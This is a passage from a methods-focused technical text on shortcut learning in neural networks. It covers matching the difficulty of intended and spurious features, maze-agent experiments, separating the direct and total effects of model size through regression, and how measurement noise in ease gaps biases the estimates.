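| Large, varying hues | 30,000 | 32,000 | 190 | 200 | −0.1 | 97% / 97% |

Colour is the spurious feature, so a negative gap means colour is easier. Enlarging the objects mainly makes shape easier, but it also makes colour slightly easier. Varying the hues from maze to maze makes colour harder without changing the outlines. The gap in the third version is within the tolerance of 0.25.

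The researchers then train 100 agents on ambiguous mazes with the matched objects, 25 for each of the four possible targets. On conflict mazes, an agent trained on the red cross chooses between a red ring and a blue cross. Each maze appears twice, with the objects' positions swapped the second time, so neither object is closer overall. The last column corrects for accidental contact, using the 20% rate.

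| Target | Decoy | Reaches the matching colour first | Seeks the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue ring | 53% | 55% |
| Red ring | Blue cross | 65% | 75% |
| Blue cross | Red ring | 41% | 35% |
| Blue ring | Red cross | 53% | 55% |

A study that used only the red ring would have found a clear preference for colour, and one that used only the blue cross would have found a preference for shape. On average, the agents seek the colour 55% of the time. If the scores of agents trained on the same target have a standard deviation of 30 points, this average has a standard error of 3 points and a 95% interval of 49% to 61%. This interval includes 50%, so the experiment has not established a remaining preference for either feature. Detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 280 agents.

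The same test gives 90% for colour with the small, pure-coloured objects, so most of the preference for colour disappeared when the researchers matched the goals.

Finally, they add counterexample mazes in which colour leads to the decoy, and count how many it takes for agents to choose by shape 90% of the time. It takes 190 with the first version of the objects, 80 with the second and 20 with the matched one. The matched objects still require 20 because the agents need some evidence to break a tie. The first and second versions require 170 and 60 more mazes than the matched one to offset an extra 410 and 140 bits, which is about 0.4 mazes per bit in both cases. The researchers then swap the roles and add counterexamples to shape. With the matched objects, 14 are enough to make agents choose by colour, which is consistent with a slight preference for colour.

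### Where matching fails

Whether two goals match in difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. Greater intensity affected Redwood Research's fine-tuned models much more than its probes, so features that are equally difficult for a probe may not be equally difficult for fine-tuning, and vice versa. A study of fine-tuning should therefore measure difficulty by training the whole network, with the same learning rate and kind of data that the study uses.

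Matching two features is circular if the measure of difficulty was fitted to the results of contests between features. Suppose researchers choose two features with the same feature strength and then find that a model follows both equally. They chose the features because models had followed them equally, so the result is no evidence about what the model does when ease is equal. The same problem affects the open mouth and the lipstick, which Dasgupta and colleagues call equally difficult because networks showed no preference between them on conflict inputs. This was adequate for checking whether exemplar bias remained when feature-level bias was zero, which was their purpose, but it cannot reveal whether networks prefer one of two equally difficult features.

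A network that learns two features equally fast when they appear alone may not use them equally when both are present. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found shape at least as easy to learn as texture, yet their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 19.5%. They attribute much of this low shape bias to the training data, because the standard recipe crops images at random, which can cut off an object's outline and make shape less reliable. With milder crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, shape bias rose to 62.2%. To avoid this problem, researchers should measure how easily each feature is learned on the same images, with the same preprocessing, that they use for the ambiguous training.

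Training is also least stable when the two goals are matched in difficulty. In Redwood Research's contests, about 40% of fine-tuning runs on nearly tied features collapsed, meaning the model gave the same answer to almost every input.

A collapsed run, in which the model always answers X with the same confidence, can look like a perfect match. The model's log-odds favour one feature on one kind of conflict input and the other feature, by the same amount, on the other kind, so they average to zero, just as they would for a model with no preference. Testing on inputs where the features agree reveals the collapse, because a collapsed model gets only half of them right. Researchers should report how many runs collapsed for each pairing instead of just dropping them, since one pairing may collapse more often than another.

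Testing several settings on both sides of the match, much as Tartaglini and colleagues tested six levels of opacity, can reduce reliance on unstable runs. Researchers can measure the ease of each feature alone, plot preference against the gap in ease, and fit a curve. The curve's value at a gap of zero estimates the preference that remains when the features are equally easy, and its slope shows how strongly ease affects the choice.

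## Separating the effect of size on difficulty from its effect on preference

Two goals that are equally hard for one model may not be equally hard for a larger one. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, all pretrained on the same text. For each of seven properties of words and texts, the study divided the number of bits a probe needed on the trained model by the number it needed on the same model before training. For grammatical properties such as part of speech, this ratio was similar across model sizes. For properties of meaning such as sentiment, it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the models with more than 100 million parameters.

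Suppose a grammatical shortcut and an intended feature based on sentiment both have a ratio of 0.40 in a small model, and both take the same number of bits on an untrained one. If the sentiment ratio falls to 0.33 in a larger model and the shortcut's ratio stays the same, the ease gap goes from 0 to +0.28, which is outside a tolerance of 0.25. The mismatch can be much larger for features that are rare in the pretraining text, since Huang and colleagues found that small models never learned some tasks that larger ones did.

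### Two questions about size

An experimenter who compares model sizes therefore has to choose what to keep the same. One option is to give every model the same training data and stimuli. The ease gap and everything else about how the model learns may then change with size, so this design measures the *total effect* of size on which feature the model follows.

The other option is to rematch the goals at every size so that the ease gap is always zero. If larger models still choose differently from smaller ones, ease can't be the reason, and the difference shows how the residual preference depends on size.

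Statisticians have long distinguished a variable's direct effect from its total effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also encourages thrombosis, so the pill could raise the risk directly but lower it overall by preventing pregnancies. In the comparison of model sizes, size corresponds to the pill and the ease gap corresponds to pregnancy. Pearl's *controlled direct effect* is the effect with the intermediate variable held at a chosen value, and rematching holds the ease gap at zero.

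The analogy isn't exact, because Pearl's definition holds every intermediate variable fixed, while rematching fixes only one. Larger networks can also memorize more counterexamples, for instance, and may train best at a different learning rate. If the residual preference changes with size, the cause could be any such difference rather than a built-in bias toward one kind of feature.

### Three model sizes, worked through

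A simple regression contains both quantities:

logit P(intended) = a + b × (ease gap) + c × log₁₀(N/N₀)

P(intended) is the share of conflict inputs on which the model follows the intended feature, and logit P is its log-odds. N is the model's size and N₀ is the smallest model's size. The constant a is the smallest model's preference when the features are equally easy, b is how strongly ease affects the choice, and c is the change in preference per tenfold increase in size when the ease gap is fixed.

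If a = 0, b = 1 and c = −0.5, the ease gap in the fixed environment is −2 for a model of relative size 1, −1 for size 10 and 0 for size 100.

| Relative size | Ease gap, fixed environment | P(intended), fixed environment | Ease gap, rematched | P(intended), rematched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

Larger models follow the intended feature more often in the fixed environment but less often in the rematched one. Each tenfold increase in size narrows the ease gap by 1, which adds 1 to the log-odds of following the intended feature. It also has a direct effect of −0.5, so the total change is +0.5. Rematching removes the gain from the narrowing gap and leaves the −0.5. The designs agree at size 100 because the gap there is already zero, so rematching changes nothing.

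Wang and colleagues kept the environment fixed and found that larger models were no more robust to a spurious correlation. Size may have changed neither the relative ease of learning the two features nor the models' preference between them, or it may have changed both in opposite directions, so that the effects cancelled.

The fixed-environment results can't determine c. With a = −1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the formula gives the same 0.12, 0.18 and 0.27, but size then has no direct effect, and rematching would give 0.27 at every size. With only one pair of features, the ease gap rises in step with size, so the regression can't separate their effects. To estimate c, researchers need either the rematched experiment or many feature pairs whose gaps differ at each size.

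### When ease matters more to larger models

The formula assumes that ease affects models of all sizes equally. Huh and colleagues claim that larger models have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which would contradict this assumption. Adding an interaction term, d × (ease gap) × log₁₀(N/N₀), lets the effect of ease vary with size. If d is positive, the easier feature has a bigger advantage in larger models for the same ease gap.

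With d = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the fixed environment gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.27, so there is no improvement from size 1 to size 10. The rematched results don't change, because the interaction term is zero whenever the gap is zero. A study that tested only matched goals would therefore miss the interaction.

The interaction also makes the direct effect of size depend on the ease gap. Each tenfold increase in size changes the log-odds by c + d × (ease gap), which is −0.5 for matched features but −1.5 at a gap of −2. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the controlled direct effect separately for each value of the intermediate variable. Researchers who expect an interaction should test every model size at the same set of gaps, such as −2, 0 and +2.

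Results should be compared in log-odds, since probabilities can make an interaction appear where there is none. In the original example without d, going from size 1 to size 100 lowers the log-odds by 1 at any fixed gap, but the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27 for matched features and only from 0.12 to 0.05 at a gap of −2. There is some evidence that log-odds are a suitable scale, as both Redwood Research and Brown and Young found that differences between scores predicted most pairwise choices. But they fitted those scores to the choices themselves, so it is still an assumption that log-odds change linearly with a separately measured ease gap.

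### Nobody matches goals in deployment

A natural objection to the rematched design is that it removes the difference in difficulty, which decides what a deployed model does. Developers train on whatever data they have, and if the shortcut is eight times easier to learn, the model will probably learn it. It is of little use to them to know what the model would have done with two equally easy features.

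A developer forecasting the effect of training a larger model on the same data wants the total effect of size, so controlling for the ease gap would give the wrong answer. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives the rule that researchers should not control for an intermediate variable when estimating a total effect.

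The residual preference is useful for forecasts about different conditions. Pearl's other example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To decide whether the drug helps people with their present habits, doctors need its total effect. To decide whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment, they need the drug's effect with and without aspirin.

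For model size, conditions change when the ease gap stops narrowing. In the worked example, the log-odds in the fixed environment rise by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in size, so a researcher who extended the trend to size 1,000 would predict 0.38. But if both features are by then so easy that the gap stays at zero, the regression gives 0.18, a decline instead of an improvement. A researcher who knew only the total effect would have no reason to expect this.

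A developer can also use the regression for a new pair of features. If the measured ease gap between them is −1 in the model of size 100, the regression predicts that the model will follow the intended feature on 12% of conflict inputs. The total effect for the old pair doesn't give this prediction, because that effect depends on how quickly the old pair's gap narrowed.

The objection still applies where gaps are large. With these values of b and c, a hundredfold increase in size has the same effect as making the shortcut twice as easy relative to the intended feature. The gaps in Lovering and colleagues' synthetic tasks were as large as −10, and a residual preference of this size would hardly matter compared with gaps that large.

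### A study that could answer both questions

The models should come from one family and share the same pretraining data. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalysed four public training runs from three families and cautions that family, size, training text, data order and randomness all varied together. A difference between two such runs can't be attributed to size.

The study then needs dozens of feature pairs, with gaps of both signs at every size. It would run every pair in the fixed environment at all sizes, and a subset in the rematched one. The smallest model must be able to learn each feature on its own. In van der Wal and colleagues' tests, models of all five sizes did no better than chance on several of the harder benchmarks, so this requirement will exclude many interesting features if the models are small.

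Researchers should measure the ease gap with at least two kinds of probe, one on frozen activations and one that trains the whole network. Van der Wal and colleagues use a probe that avoids some of the problems with frozen activations. It learns a weighted average of all layers, so nobody has to choose one. It counts the information in the probe's weights instead of using a fixed first block. They also divide the result by that for an untrained model of the same size, so the extra width of a larger model's activations affects both numbers.

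Training length is harder to equalize. A larger model usually reaches a given training loss in fewer steps, so when all models train for the same number of steps, it has more steps left after reaching that loss to move from the shortcut to the intended feature. Stopping all models at the same loss avoids this but gives the larger ones fewer updates. The simplest solution is to save checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and report the preference at both equal steps and equal loss, over a range of learning rates.

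The same problem arises in pretraining. Average accuracy fell between roughly step 10,000 and step 100,000 for every model size that van der Wal and colleagues studied except the largest, so the final checkpoint isn't the best for every size.

Experiments with agents should also measure how often the agent reaches neither goal, since a weak agent may fail to reach either. Brown and Young recorded a third outcome for episodes that ended after 200 steps without the agent reaching either object. Small networks will probably fail this way more often, and counting those episodes as choices would make size appear to change preference when it only changed competence.

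The study should report the ease gap alongside the preference for every feature pair and model size. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* doesn't report the gap at every size, so readers can't separate the effect of size on difficulty from its effect on preference.

### Which models are available

Several public collections of models would allow part of this study.

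| Collection | Parameters | Largest relative to smallest | Training runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | about 860 times | 1 |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 29 times | 10 |
| OLMo-2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | 13 times | 1 in Liu and colleagues' comparison |
| GPT-2 on OpenWebText | 117 and 345 million | 3 times | 5 |

Pythia has the widest range of sizes, but with one run per size, a researcher can't separate the effect of size from that of the random seed. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, explains that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in compute. PolyPythias adds nine seeds at the five smallest sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. The OLMo-2 models, which Liu and colleagues used to compare sizes within a family, are closer to current models but span only a 13-fold range of sizes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are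 Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used the GPT-2 models, but had to drop one seed at each size because of a known problem with one of the medium runs.

The random seed can change a model's answers even when average performance looks stable. PolyPythias models of the same size but with different seeds scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests but agreed only moderately on individual answers (a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also had sudden spikes in loss and performed noticeably worse. Such outliers appeared only at the largest size, so keeping or dropping them would change the estimated effect of size. Researchers should set an exclusion rule in advance and report results with and without the outliers.

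Huang and colleagues' method offers more control over difficulty. They mixed artificial tasks into the pretraining text at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Researchers could insert two features this way and adjust how often each occurs until they are equally easy, without changing the fine-tuning stimuli. But each adjustment would require another pretraining run at every model size.

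### How many training runs

Each pretraining run counts as one observation. Suppose a model's average log-odds vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of c is −0.5. With ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, the estimate of c would have a standard error of 0.27, and the chance of detecting the effect would be about 45%. An 80% chance would take about 24 seeds per size, or 120 runs.

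If the standard deviation were 0.5, the existing ten seeds would be enough, with a 95% chance of detecting the effect. Estimating the standard deviation requires a pilot study.

A wider range of sizes helps more than extra seeds. With models of relative size 1, 10 and 100, 16 seeds per size (48 runs) would be enough, though the largest models would be expensive to train. These counts are optimistic because they are based on treating the effect of the ease gap as known, and estimating it from the same data adds uncertainty.

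Testing more feature pairs reduces the error from any one pair, but it can't replace running more seeds. Pairs that share a feature also aren't independent. Redwood Research's 663 pairs came from only 37 features, so the effective sample size for a claim about features in general would be closer to 37 than 663.

### When the gap is measured with noise

Noise in the ease gap can also create or hide an effect of size. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated a summer in which hot days increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat, a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make this worse because they make the false effect easier to detect.

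In the regression on model size, the heat rating corresponds to the measured ease gap. Let λ be its reliability, the share of its variation among feature pairs at one size that reflects real differences in ease. If the true gap rises by δ with each tenfold increase in size, a linear regression on the log-odds tends towards

estimated b = λb
estimated c = c + (1 − λ) b δ

The part of the ease effect that the noisy measurement misses goes to size instead. In the worked example, δ is 1.

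| Reliability of the measured gap | Estimated b | Estimated c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

At a reliability of 0.5, the estimated direct effect of size is zero, and at 0.3 it has the wrong sign. As reliability falls to zero, the estimate approaches the total effect of +0.5. If the true direct effect, c, were positive, noise would exaggerate it. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports the same pattern in simulations, where measurement error inflates an effect when the two variables are positively correlated and affect the outcome in the same direction.

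When the variable of interest is measured exactly, as a model's parameter count is, the false effect keeps growing as the control gets noisier. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false effects were most common at moderate reliability, which would imply that a very poor probe is safer than a mediocre one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traces their finding to the assumption that both variables are equally unreliable.

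The severity of this problem depends on which feature pairs the researchers choose. In the 2023 GPT-2 experiment with toxic text, relative extractability had standard deviations of up to about 20%, or 0.29 on the scale of the ease gap. With an error of 0.29, reliability is 0.92 and the estimate of c is −0.42 if the true gaps vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. If all the pairs are nearly matched, with a standard deviation of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.43 and the estimate is +0.07. A regression therefore needs pairs with a wide range of gaps.

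Averaging five probe runs per gap would raise the 0.43 to about 0.79. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend another remedy, a structural equation model. It treats several noisy measurements, such as the results of different probes, as signs of one underlying quantity and estimates their errors together with the model's other parameters. Neither remedy helps if every probe is wrong in the same way. Zoh and colleagues compare this to a mismarked measuring tape, which gives the same wrong length each time.

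Rematching has a similar problem. Researchers who adjust the stimuli until the measured gap first falls within the tolerance will sometimes stop too early, because noise makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the worked example, the smallest model starts at −2 and needs the most adjustment, while the largest needs none. The leftover gap would therefore lower P(intended) most in the smallest model and hide part of the decline in P(intended) with size. Researchers can remove this bias by measuring the final stimuli again with new probe seeds and reporting that result instead of the one that ended the search.
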